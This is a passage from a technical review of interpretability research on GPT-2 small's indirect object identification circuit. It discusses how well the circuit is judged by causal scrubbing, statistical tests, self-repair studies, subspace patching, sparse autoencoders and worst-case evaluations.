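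Variengien attributed the drop from 87% to resampling, which does more damage here than averaging, and to causal scrubbing's selection of paths, which blocks shortcuts that a node test allows. He still thought the circuit was among the best small sets of paths for explaining the model's performance, but he thought many other paths also mattered. The results made him less confident in the explanation, though not enough to strongly question the paper's claims. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both causal scrubbing and the IOI study, later called the IOI results "mediocre."

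Miller and colleagues' edge test also blocks shortcuts, but it raised the score above 100%, while causal scrubbing lowered it to 50%. The two tests use different replacement values, and one isolates single edges while the other isolates whole paths, so it is unclear which difference matters more. Together, the results are better evidence that the diagram omits important connections than that it captures any particular percentage of the mechanism.

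Passing causal scrubbing would not have proved the diagram correct either. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example in which the right answer is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. A model that always outputs the first bit is wrong half the time. To test the false hypothesis that this model uses only the second bit, causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and randomizes the first. This corrects some of the model's answers and makes others wrong, so its average error remains one half and the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

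Redwood also warns that an explanation can seem complete because it leaves out components that oppose the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers.

### Comparing the circuit with random ones

A percentage also doesn't indicate how well an arbitrary set of connections would do. For comparison, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. They applied three strict tests to six published circuits. For the IOI task, they ablated edges by replacing their values with values from prompts with different names. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the researchers reject only if the data would be unlikely under it.

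| Test | Null hypothesis | IOI result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Rejected, since it did so on 24% |
| Independence | With the circuit knocked out, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Rejected (p = 0.01) |
| Minimality | Removing any one edge of the circuit matters more than removing at least 90% of randomly added edges | Rejected for some edges |

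An ideal circuit would satisfy the null hypothesis in all three tests, so a rejection means the circuit failed. The IOI circuit and the GPT-2 small circuit for comparing years failed all three tests. Two compiled Tracr circuits passed all three. A circuit for induction in a two-layer model passed the independence and minimality tests.

The main text reports that the circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test, but an appendix reports that it failed and that fewer than half of its edges had a significant effect.

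The equivalence test ignores the size of the difference between the circuit's score and the model's, so failing it is less serious than it sounds. A circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. The 24% figure also depends on the knockout. In Miller and colleagues' edge test with a median above 100%, the circuit must have scored higher than the model on more than half of the prompts, setting aside the rare ones where the model prefers the wrong name.

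The independence result is more informative because it shows that the rest of the model still contains information relevant to the task, which agrees with the failures in Wang and colleagues' completeness test. But the test detects any statistical relationship, however weak. The measured dependence rounded to 0.001 for both the IOI circuit and the induction circuit, yet only the IOI circuit failed. A circuit can also pass because the test had too little data to detect a relationship, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

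Wang and colleagues' minimality test did not compare the circuit's components with irrelevant ones. Shi and colleagues made this comparison by adding random paths to the circuit and measuring the effect of removing an edge from them, using 10,000 such edges for IOI. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges with little effect on its faithfulness, compared with about 50% for the year-comparison circuit. However, their test removes each edge while the rest of the circuit is intact, so it probably counts the backup heads' edges as unnecessary.

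Shi and colleagues also ran two more lenient tests, in which the circuit only had to do better than random circuits. This is easy when the random circuits are the same size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits tested beat every one of 100 random sets of edges of the same size. But the IOI circuit was also significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Even circuits that large usually lack something important. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a mechanism with 50 essential edges would keep all of them only about once in 200 attempts. The IOI circuit's advantage over these large circuits is strong evidence that Wang and colleagues found connections that matter for the task.

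In the other lenient test, removing the IOI circuit did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. It even did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This may be because a fully ablated model has little preference between the names, while a model missing only this circuit may be pushed toward the wrong one. The effect disappeared under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against judging a circuit only by how much damage its removal causes, especially when the replacement values come from other prompts.

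## Close studies of single heads and signals

Wang and colleagues named most of the circuit's heads for what they do on IOI prompts, so a name may describe only one case of a more general function. Later researchers studied individual heads and signals from the circuit in more depth, often on ordinary text.

### Why two heads oppose the right answer

The Negative Name Movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the correct name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They concluded that its main function is to suppress copying, in three steps:

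1. Earlier components predict a word that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes the right word, "war", more likely.

The same steps explain the head's behavior on IOI prompts, where the copied word is the correct answer. The Name Movers in layer 9 write "Mary" into the stream, so 10.7 attends to the earlier "Mary" and lowers its logit. To check this link, McDougall and colleagues replaced the Name Movers' input to the two Negative Name Movers with activations from ABC prompts. The Negative Name Movers then attended almost equally to IO and S1, with a difference of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10. Where they attend therefore depends on the Name Movers.

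McDougall and colleagues also found the mechanism in the weights of head 10.7. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the head's output if it attended only to that token. In 84.7% of cases, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell the most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". They then gave the head a query representing a prediction of one token and compared it with keys for the whole vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the predicted token.

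To measure how much of the head's behavior this explains, they removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the token's own logit. They compared the result with a knockout of the head's direct effect on the logits:

share explained = 1 − (KL divergence with only copy suppression left) / (KL divergence with the direct effect knocked out)

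The result was 76.9%, measured by KL divergence. This is high for a head's behavior on ordinary text, but the figure depends on the measure. The same experiment preserved 82% of the head's effect on average loss, but only 45% of the average size of its effect on each token's loss, regardless of whether the effect helped or hurt. The test is also fairly lenient, since many other heads scored above 50% for KL divergence, although none scored as high as head 10.7.

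A stricter test used only the predicted token's unembedding direction to decide where head 10.7 attends. This explained 25% of the head's effect, rising to 61% after McDougall and colleagues included related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitted two extra parameters for every token in the vocabulary. The head's query therefore contains something else that matters, which they did not identify.

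These results partly support Wang and colleagues' guess that the negative heads hedge the model's predictions. Most heads make the predictions more concentrated, but head 10.7 spreads them out. Removing its direct effect changed the model from overconfident overall to underconfident. However, 10.7 mainly acts on words that have already appeared rather than reducing confidence in general, and it makes the prediction worse on almost as many tokens as it improves.

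The head's useful effect also doesn't explain why training produced it. McDougall and colleagues suggest two alternatives to hedging. The head may correct earlier heads that copy too freely, or it may offset a tendency to repeat the current word, caused by GPT-2 small using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The second alternative can't be the whole explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. They did not test which explanation is right.

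### What happens when a head is missing

Copy suppression also helps explain why knocking out all three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. When the Name Movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads suppress it less, which recovers part of the loss without any other head taking over. McDougall and colleagues ablated the Name Movers, added up the resulting changes in later components, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

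According to McDougall and colleagues' analysis of the weights, the Name Movers' output makes the Backup Name Movers attend less to the name that has just been copied. Without that output, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves. It is still unclear which signal in the output they respond to. It is not simply the name's unembedding vector, since removing that direction from the change in their queries made little difference to most backup heads.

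The following invented numbers show how this affects a knockout. Each row gives a contribution to the logit difference.

| Source | Normal run | Name Movers knocked out | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name Movers | 4.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| Negative Name Movers | −2.0 | −0.6 | +1.4 |
| Backup Name Movers | 0.4 | 2.5 | +2.1 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 3.4 | 2.9 | −0.5 |

A researcher who saw only the totals would credit the Name Movers with 0.5, although they contribute 4.0 in a normal run. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the difference as

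self-repair = change in the output − change in the component's direct effect

In the example, this is −0.5 − (−4.0) = 3.5. The negative heads account for 1.4 of it, or 40%, close to the share McDougall and colleagues measured.

### Self-repair without dropout

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might cause backup behavior. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a language model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how the later layers' direct effects changed.

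After knockouts in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from attention layers that contributed more than usual. The rest came from MLPs that normally lower the logit of the most likely word and did so less after the knockout, much like the negative heads in GPT-2 small. The MLPs' share of the repair changed with depth, and for knockouts at layer 23 of 32, they accounted for almost all of it.

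This result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say it disproves the dropout hypothesis, but they knocked out whole layers, in a different model and on a different task, so dropout might still have encouraged the particular backup heads in GPT-2 small. Training GPT-2 small with and without dropout would test the hypothesis more directly.

Rushing and Nanda extended the evidence to single heads on ordinary text. The models they studied included Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout. In the main experiment, they resampled each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. Resampling many of the heads in later layers changed the output less than their direct contribution would suggest. The model's repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

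They also found self-repair for heads in the last layer, which have no later heads or MLPs to compensate for them in Pythia-1B. The explanation is layer norm. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, and layer norm then scales up everything that remains. If S and S′ are the sizes of the stream before and after the knockout, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

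Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02 after the knockout. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets almost 40% of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer norm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider the figure rough because the ratios were often extreme and they had to cap them.

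This mechanism should matter less for IOI, because researchers measure the difference between two logits. Scaling a difference of 3.56 by 1.02 adds only 0.07. The negative and backup heads are therefore more likely to explain most of the self-repair on that task.

Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair in MLPs to a small number of neurons. These neurons partly cancel what an earlier head writes, so they cancel less when the head is missing. In over 40% of the cases they examined in Llama-7B, the neuron with the largest effect made up for at least 10% of a head's contribution by itself. But different neurons do this on different text. When they ablated one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

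Their results also call the name "Backup Name Mover" into question. On more general text, these heads sometimes copy names even when no heads have been knocked out. They also began copying names on IOI prompts when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. This suggests that both classes respond to a similar signal, and that the Name Movers, which mostly come earlier, remove it after acting on it. If so, the backup heads are ordinary name movers that usually come too late to be needed on this task. Rushing and Nanda describe the broader version of this idea as speculative and note that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to have replacements of this kind.

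They argue that incomplete self-repair is a manageable problem for circuit research. A few components matter far more than the rest, so researchers should still detect them after a partial repair. Components near the cutoff for importance are more likely to be misclassified. The problem can be worse on a narrow task, as with the Name Movers, where the repair was almost complete.

A knockout can also make components look too important. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while replacing their values with those from other questions had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so the model relied on them but didn't get the answer from them.

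### Finding the direction of the position signal

Wang and colleagues showed that the S-Inhibition heads carry a position signal by swapping the heads' whole outputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, tried to find the exact direction in the model's activations that represents it. They used subspace patching, which replaces only part of an activation:

patched activation = a + (v·a′ − v·a) v

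Here a is the activation on the current prompt, a′ is the activation on another prompt, and v is a vector of length 1. The part of a at right angles to v stays the same. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find the v for which replacing the component of a along v best changes the model's output in the intended way.

DAS risks finding a direction the model does not normally use. For example, a network could take a number x, compute three hidden values (x, 0, x), and output twice the second value plus the third. The output is always x, which comes entirely from the third value. The first value is disconnected, since changing it never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero in normal use but would affect the output if it changed.

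Suppose x is 1 and we patch from a run where x is 5, using the direction halfway between the first two values, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). The patch therefore changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it should after a successful patch. But the third value, which normally carries the information, is unchanged. The patch used the difference between inputs in the disconnected first value to activate the dormant second one.

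Transformers have many dimensions in which this problem can arise. Each MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden values and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda ran DAS at END on both this MLP and the residual stream after layer 8, patching between prompts with the two names in opposite orders.

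The table shows how much of the normal logit difference each patch removed. A result above 100% means that, on average, the wrong name had a higher logit than the correct one.

| What they replaced | Hidden values of the layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
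| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect disappears without the disconnected part, although the direction looks important by itself. Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly helps the model. DAS could find a direction with a stronger effect even in an MLP with random weights, so its success is weak evidence of what the MLP has learned.

The evidence for the residual-stream direction is much stronger. Its "disconnected" part is whatever the Name Movers' queries can't read, and removing that part makes little difference. The direction is also similar to the one that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention between the two names (cosine similarity 0.78, where 1 means identical), and the S-Inhibition heads write to it. This is good evidence that a single direction carries most of the position signal at that point.

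### The dispute over the "illusion"

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them had developed DAS, and they think such directions reflect how the network really represents information.

They argue that the test for an illusion would also reject good explanations. In the three-value network, they took the third hidden value, the direction everyone agrees is faithful, and removed the part that can't affect the output. Patching from 5 into 1 along what was left gave 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remained.

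However, this calculation uses a vector shorter than 1. The original test patches along the subspace that the remaining vector spans, so the vector must be rescaled to length 1. The output is then 5, and the faithful direction passes. Wu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it makes it smaller. The misleading direction also passes, so the test still can't distinguish the two directions in the small network. With only one output, every direction that can affect the output has the same remaining part after rescaling. The example is therefore little evidence about whether the test works in GPT-2 small.

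Wu and colleagues' other main objection is to the measurement. The MLP direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference but changed the model's prediction to the wrong name on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The original paper defends the logit difference on the grounds that several components often share a signal, so a component that consistently removes half of the difference would matter even if it rarely changed the answer alone.

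Both groups agree that the layer 8 MLP does little to carry the position signal. They disagree about whether DAS found something misleading or found nothing. I think the warning is still useful, because a researcher without a known circuit for comparison could easily report a 46.7% effect as a discovery. Patching the whole MLP is a simple extra check that avoids the disputed decomposition. It can't rule out two real signals in the MLP that cancel out, but the result with random weights makes that explanation less plausible.

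Wu and colleagues also used DAS to study where the position signal appears. They measured how often a patch changed the prediction to the other name. The success rate was about 11% for the residual stream before layer 8, 48% for the output of that layer's attention heads, and 69% for the stream afterwards. Patching any single head in layer 8 never succeeded. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 mattered most, in agreement with Wang and colleagues, but patching both together succeeded less than 20% of the time.

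They conclude that the signal is spread across many heads. The results for single heads are weak evidence for this, since a patch that halved the logit difference on every prompt would still score zero. Also, the S-Inhibition heads in layer 7 have already written to the residual stream by layer 8, so a patch in layer 8 has to overcome their contribution.

### Sparse features inside the circuit

DAS looks for the direction that represents one chosen variable, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels. The autoencoder's features are therefore hard to judge, because researchers usually don't know which ones it should have found.

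Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the IOI circuit to create a standard for comparison. Wang and colleagues' account suggests that three facts about a prompt matter: the IO name, the S name and the order of the names. They therefore approximated activations throughout the circuit as

activation ≈ average + u_IO + u_S + u_order

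To get the vector for "Mary" as the IO name, they averaged the activation over all prompts with that IO name and subtracted the overall average. To change the name to "Alice", they subtracted the vector for "Mary" and added the one for "Alice". At least 80% of the time, the model's prediction then matched the one it made when they inserted the real activation from the corresponding prompt. (This test was often uninformative for changes to the S name, because the predictions mostly matched even without an edit.) The three facts therefore seem to capture most of the information the circuit uses on these prompts.

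They then tested whether sparse autoencoders could do the same without labels. With autoencoders trained on IOI prompts, they could change the name order by editing two to six features, and could change the IO name slightly. Autoencoders trained on web text often needed 32 or more edits for a clear effect. These autoencoders performed about as well as ones built from random directions and trained on IOI prompts, even though many of their features had sensible interpretations, such as a particular name in a particular position. Features that are easy to interpret are therefore not always good for controlling the model. Makelov and colleagues did not tune the autoencoders extensively, so better training might narrow the gap.

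The autoencoders also missed information that the model uses. The query of Name Mover 10.0 contains both the IO and S names, and removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Autoencoders trained on this query consistently found features for individual IO names but few for S names. The vectors for IO names were slightly longer on average. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the IO part of the activation, the autoencoders found more features for S names, an effect they call feature occlusion. They also found that an autoencoder could split a variable with only two values into many features that were harder to interpret.

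This query also contains the IO name, which adds to Wang and colleagues' account, in which the query mainly keeps a Name Mover from attending to the wrong name. The IO name most likely comes from the Name Movers in layer 9, which write it at END before head 10.0 reads from that position.

Kissane and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to study the position signal in layer 5, could not trace the whole circuit through autoencoder features. They replaced each attention layer's output with its autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the effect on the logit difference. The reconstructions were not good enough in layer 0 or in the later layers, which contain the S-Inhibition heads and both kinds of Name Mover. One likely reason is that those layers need separate features for many names, each of which is rare in the training text.

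Moghadasi and Ghaderi used an autoencoder to look for the causes of failures in their 300-prompt audit. They compared 24,576 features of the residual stream just before layer 8 between the 61 prompts the model failed and the 239 it got right. After correcting for the number of comparisons, 146 features differed significantly. The strongest feature's activation averaged 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, and its automatically generated label was "cryptographic keys".

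Almost all the failures that activated the feature came from prompts about "the keys", which the model rarely got right. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had averaged each feature over the last three tokens, so on a prompt ending in "the keys to", the feature could have been responding just to the word "keys". Its activation on these failures therefore doesn't show that the model confused house keys with encryption keys, or that such confusion disrupted the circuit.

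They tested the explanation by removing the feature from the residual stream at every position. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy on the 45 prompts about keys should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one prompt. The features also predicted failure no better than the original activations. A simple classifier ranked a random failure above a random success about 93% of the time using either the 100 most informative features or the 768 raw activations.

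In repeats of the audit with five random seeds, the model failed 75.0% to 93.3% of the prompts about keys each time, but the "cryptographic keys" feature ranked first in only one run. The word's effect on accuracy is therefore well supported, but the proposed mechanism is not.

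## New prompts and the model's own mistakes

If GPT-2 small solves the IOI task by discarding the name that occurs twice, it should have trouble when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about the indirect object between the two clauses, such as "Mary had a good day." As a control, they added the same kind of sentence about the subject, whose name then appears three times.

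| Prompts | Average logit difference | Average probability of IO | Prompts on which S beats IO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary IOI prompts | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| One extra mention of S | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| One extra mention of IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The model did slightly better than usual on the control prompts, so an extra sentence doesn't hurt performance by itself. But an extra mention of the right name cuts the logit difference by about two thirds. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition to tell the names apart, as we would expect from the circuit.

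Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also don't fully understand how the model processes these prompts. The S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second mention of both names. Neither IOI nor ABC prompts produce this pattern, so the original analysis doesn't cover it.

The result also doesn't quite match the three-step procedure the circuit is supposed to implement. A model that drops every repeated name would have no names left on these prompts and should do no better than chance. GPT-2 small still ranked the right name higher on 76.6% of them, so it must have some other way of selecting a name.

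### A circuit that outperforms the model

Wang and colleagues ran only the full model on these prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ran the circuit. Their DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy" before the second clause, and their TripleIO prompts add another sentence about Mary. They expected the circuit to fail on both, and even to answer "John" on TripleIO prompts, because "Mary" is the most repeated name in them.

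They generated 200 prompts of each kind and isolated the circuit with mean ablation. The last column gives results for versions of the circuit with extra connections.

| Mentions of IO | Full model | 26-head circuit | Circuit as a share of model | Circuit with extra connections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% | Not applicable |
| Two (DoubleIO) | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% | 1.62 |
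| Three (TripleIO) | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% | 0.97 |

The model does worse with each extra mention of "Mary", but the circuit's performance hardly changes. On TripleIO prompts, the circuit's logit difference is more than 2.5 times the model's.

The circuit answers correctly because the choice of token positions in it has, in effect, already identified the wrong name. The heads that detect a repeated name belong to the circuit only at S2, so the knockout replaces their outputs at the second "Mary" with averages. The circuit therefore receives the information that "John" has occurred before, but not that "Mary" has, and its S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers away from "John" as usual. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking".

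The heads' attention patterns support this account. In the full model, S-Inhibition Head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". Nainani and colleagues traced this change back through Induction Heads 5.5 and 5.9 to Duplicate Token Head 3.0. S-Inhibition Heads 7.3 and 7.9 strongly favor the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still usually answers correctly.

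To find out how the full model handles the new prompts, Nainani and colleagues repeated the path-patching search on them. They found the same heads as before at every stage. The circuit came much closer to the model when they also let its three Duplicate Token Heads and two Previous Token Heads process the second mention of "Mary". This added ten connections to the original 110 and brought the circuit's logit difference to 77% of the model's. TripleIO prompts needed twenty extra connections, which brought the logit difference to 79% of the model's.

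Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, since they could reuse all 26, but less fair for the published circuit, which also specifies positions and no longer behaves like the model on these prompts. The problem could not have appeared on ordinary IOI prompts, because a name repeats in them only at S2.

The enlarged circuits also don't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Name order seems to matter, since the model's logit difference on DoubleIO prompts was 2.83 when the indirect object came first and 1.20 when the subject did. Previous Token Head 2.2 attends more to whichever name came first (a weight of about 0.57, versus 0.27 for the other name). Nainani and colleagues suggest that the choice depends partly on this head, but they report only its attention here, which doesn't show that it causes the difference.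 The first name is also followed by "and", so the head may be responding to that word instead of the order.

### Worst cases

A circuit can also fail on ordinary IOI prompts without much effect on its average score. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for such failures by finding the prompts on which the circuit's output differs most from the model's. They measured the KL divergence between the two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary, and isolated the circuit by resampling the edges outside it.

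Random sampling can't find the true worst case, but it can put a limit on how bad all but the worst few percent of cases are. Suppose a researcher measures n independent cases, sorts them from best to worst, and takes the one at rank k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a small safety margin. This value is at least as high as the true p-th percentile with probability

P(fewer than k of the n cases fall below the true percentile)

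which follows a binomial distribution. For the 99th percentile and a margin of half a percentage point, 1,049 cases are enough for 95% confidence.

In one version of the experiment, each replacement value came from a prompt with the same place and object but different names. Over a million pairs of prompts, the average divergence was 0.59, the 99th percentile was 2.49 and the maximum was 8.83. The circuit for comparing years did much better, with a maximum of 0.60, about the same as the IOI circuit's average.

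The paper lists ten of the worst IOI pairs from this version. On all ten, the model predicts the right name but the circuit predicts the subject. In one, Jacob gives someone a necklace after having fun with Stephen. The model predicts "Stephen", while the circuit gives "Jacob" a logit 6.5 higher than any other word's. The prompts look ordinary, so these failures are a problem for the claim that the circuit describes how the model handles this kind of sentence.

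In a harsher version, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let any prompt supply the replacement values, even one with a different place and object, because place and object have no role in Wang and colleagues' explanation. The average divergence rose to 5.15 and the maximum to 14.64. The circuit did especially badly on prompts about romantic objects, such as "kiss" and "necklace". To explain this, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when such objects appear, although the dataset contained only eight objects.

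The figures for the harsher version are hard to trust, because some of them don't fit the outputs listed beside them. One pair has a reported divergence of 13.50, although the model and the circuit both rank the right name first by more than a full logit. The divergence between two such outputs should be closer to 1. The figures for the version with matching places and objects don't have this problem.

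The romantic explanation is also uncertain. "Basketball" and "kiss" each appear four times among the ten worst pairs in the harsher version. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name, and the prompt that supplied the replacement values contains only names usually given to men. The circuit might therefore be missing information about gender rather than romance. Ten extreme cases, several of which share a prompt, aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

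### One circuit or several

Wang and colleagues looked for a single circuit that works across all their prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. They started from the components that directly affect the answer and worked backwards, identifying the "signals" from earlier components that made each head attend where it did. They then grouped the prompts by how many signals their circuits shared.

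The circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two clear groups, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts. Within each group, the 15 templates made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits instead formed many small groups according to the prompts' wording. In mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by template structure and then by language.

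Many heads in GPT-2 small receive similar signals for ABBA and BABA prompts. Name Mover 9.9 is an exception, since the signals that determine its query at END point in roughly opposite directions for the two types. Franco and colleagues illustrate this with the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and S-Inhibition Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", which causes Head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". In an ABBA prompt the correct name comes first, so a second-item signal can't identify it. The signals for ABBA prompts have vaguer descriptions, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

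A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive but not conclusive. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed their test for a consistent meaning. The method also stops at MLPs, so it can't show what leads an MLP to write a signal.

Franco and colleagues conclude that the two name orders involve different mechanisms, but a single mechanism could produce much of the same pattern. The position signal that Wang and colleagues found indicates whether to avoid the first name or the second, so it should have opposite values for the two orders. A head that reads this signal would receive opposing inputs even if the model used the same procedure for both orders.

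The original account set aside the Name Movers' keys, but they matter in the BABA example. When the model processes "Kelly", it already has enough context to identify the name as the second of two. In this example, the key contains that information, which helps head 9.9 attend to "Kelly".

Faithfulness scores can't show whether a set of prompts involves one mechanism or several. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two tasks, IOI and continuing a repeating list of names. They used an automated search to find circuits with 5% of GPT-2 small's edges, and scored each circuit so that 1 matches the full model and 0 matches an empty circuit.

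| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on IOI | Score on repeating lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IOI only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Repeating lists only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Each single-task circuit does poorly on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit does as well on each task as that task's own circuit. The mixed circuit mostly combines the other two. Of its edges, 27% are in both, 39% only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the list circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it covered two tasks.

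Rai and colleagues then tested whether the IOI task might itself be a mixture. They started with ordinary two-person prompts in both name orders and made six variants:

- only ABBA prompts
- only BABA prompts
- passive sentences, which end with "by" instead of "to"
- sentences about three people, two of whom give something to the third
- prompts with an extra sentence that repeats the indirect object
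- prompts with "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names

They searched for a separate circuit for each of the seven versions and compared versions that differed in one respect, which gave seven pairs. For versions i and j, a circuit found on i failed to transfer to j if

(score on j of the circuit found on j) − (score on j of the circuit found on i) > noise

The noise level came from repeatedly resampling the test prompts and was between 0.03 and 0.10 for IOI in GPT-2 small.

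In GPT-2 small, none of the seven IOI pairs transferred in both directions. Six transferred in one direction and one in neither. All three pairs of repeating-list variants transferred both ways in the same model, so the test can be passed. The IOI results were slightly better in two larger models, where one of the seven pairs transferred both ways in Llama-3.1-8B and two did in Qwen2.5-7B.

These results make it doubtful that one small set of edges serves every kind of IOI prompt equally well, but they don't show that each kind has its own mechanism. The test counts even a small loss as a failure if it exceeds the noise. We would also expect one-way transfer if one circuit contained another, as Nainani and colleagues' DoubleIO circuit contains the original. GPT-2 small was right on only 60.8% of the three-person prompts and 68.4% of those with the extra sentence, so the circuits for these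 variants describe its behavior on a task it often fails. The two studies are compatible if the model uses mostly the same heads for every kind of prompt but changes which information passes between them.

### The mistakes that the circuit leaves out

GPT-2 small's errors on ordinary IOI prompts are so rare that they barely affect an average, but a circuit that explains the model's behavior should make the same mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026) tested this. It compared only the logits of the two names and counted an error whenever the model gave the subject's name the higher logit, which happened on 884 of 100,000 prompts. It then measured how often the 26-head circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong.

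| Knockout | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean ablation | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample ablation | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal ablation | Almost 100% | 10.0% |

The results in the first column are less impressive than they look, because a rule that always chose the indirect object would score 100% there and 0% in the second column without using any of the model's mechanism. Under mean ablation, the circuit's scores are fairly close to that rule's.

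There are only two names to choose from, so the circuit gives the right answer whenever it fails to reproduce one of the model's errors. But it also makes errors of its own. The two have similar error rates but mostly fail on different prompts. Under mean ablation, the percentages imply that the circuit makes roughly 600 errors per 100,000 prompts, compared with the model's 884, and that both fail on only about 134 of the same prompts.

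The circuit agrees with the model far less often on the model's errors than on its correct answers. Weak preferences, which any small disturbance could reverse, explain very little of this gap. The researchers matched 805 of the errors with correct answers on which the model's preference was about equally strong, and the circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the errors.

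#### Adding the missing parts

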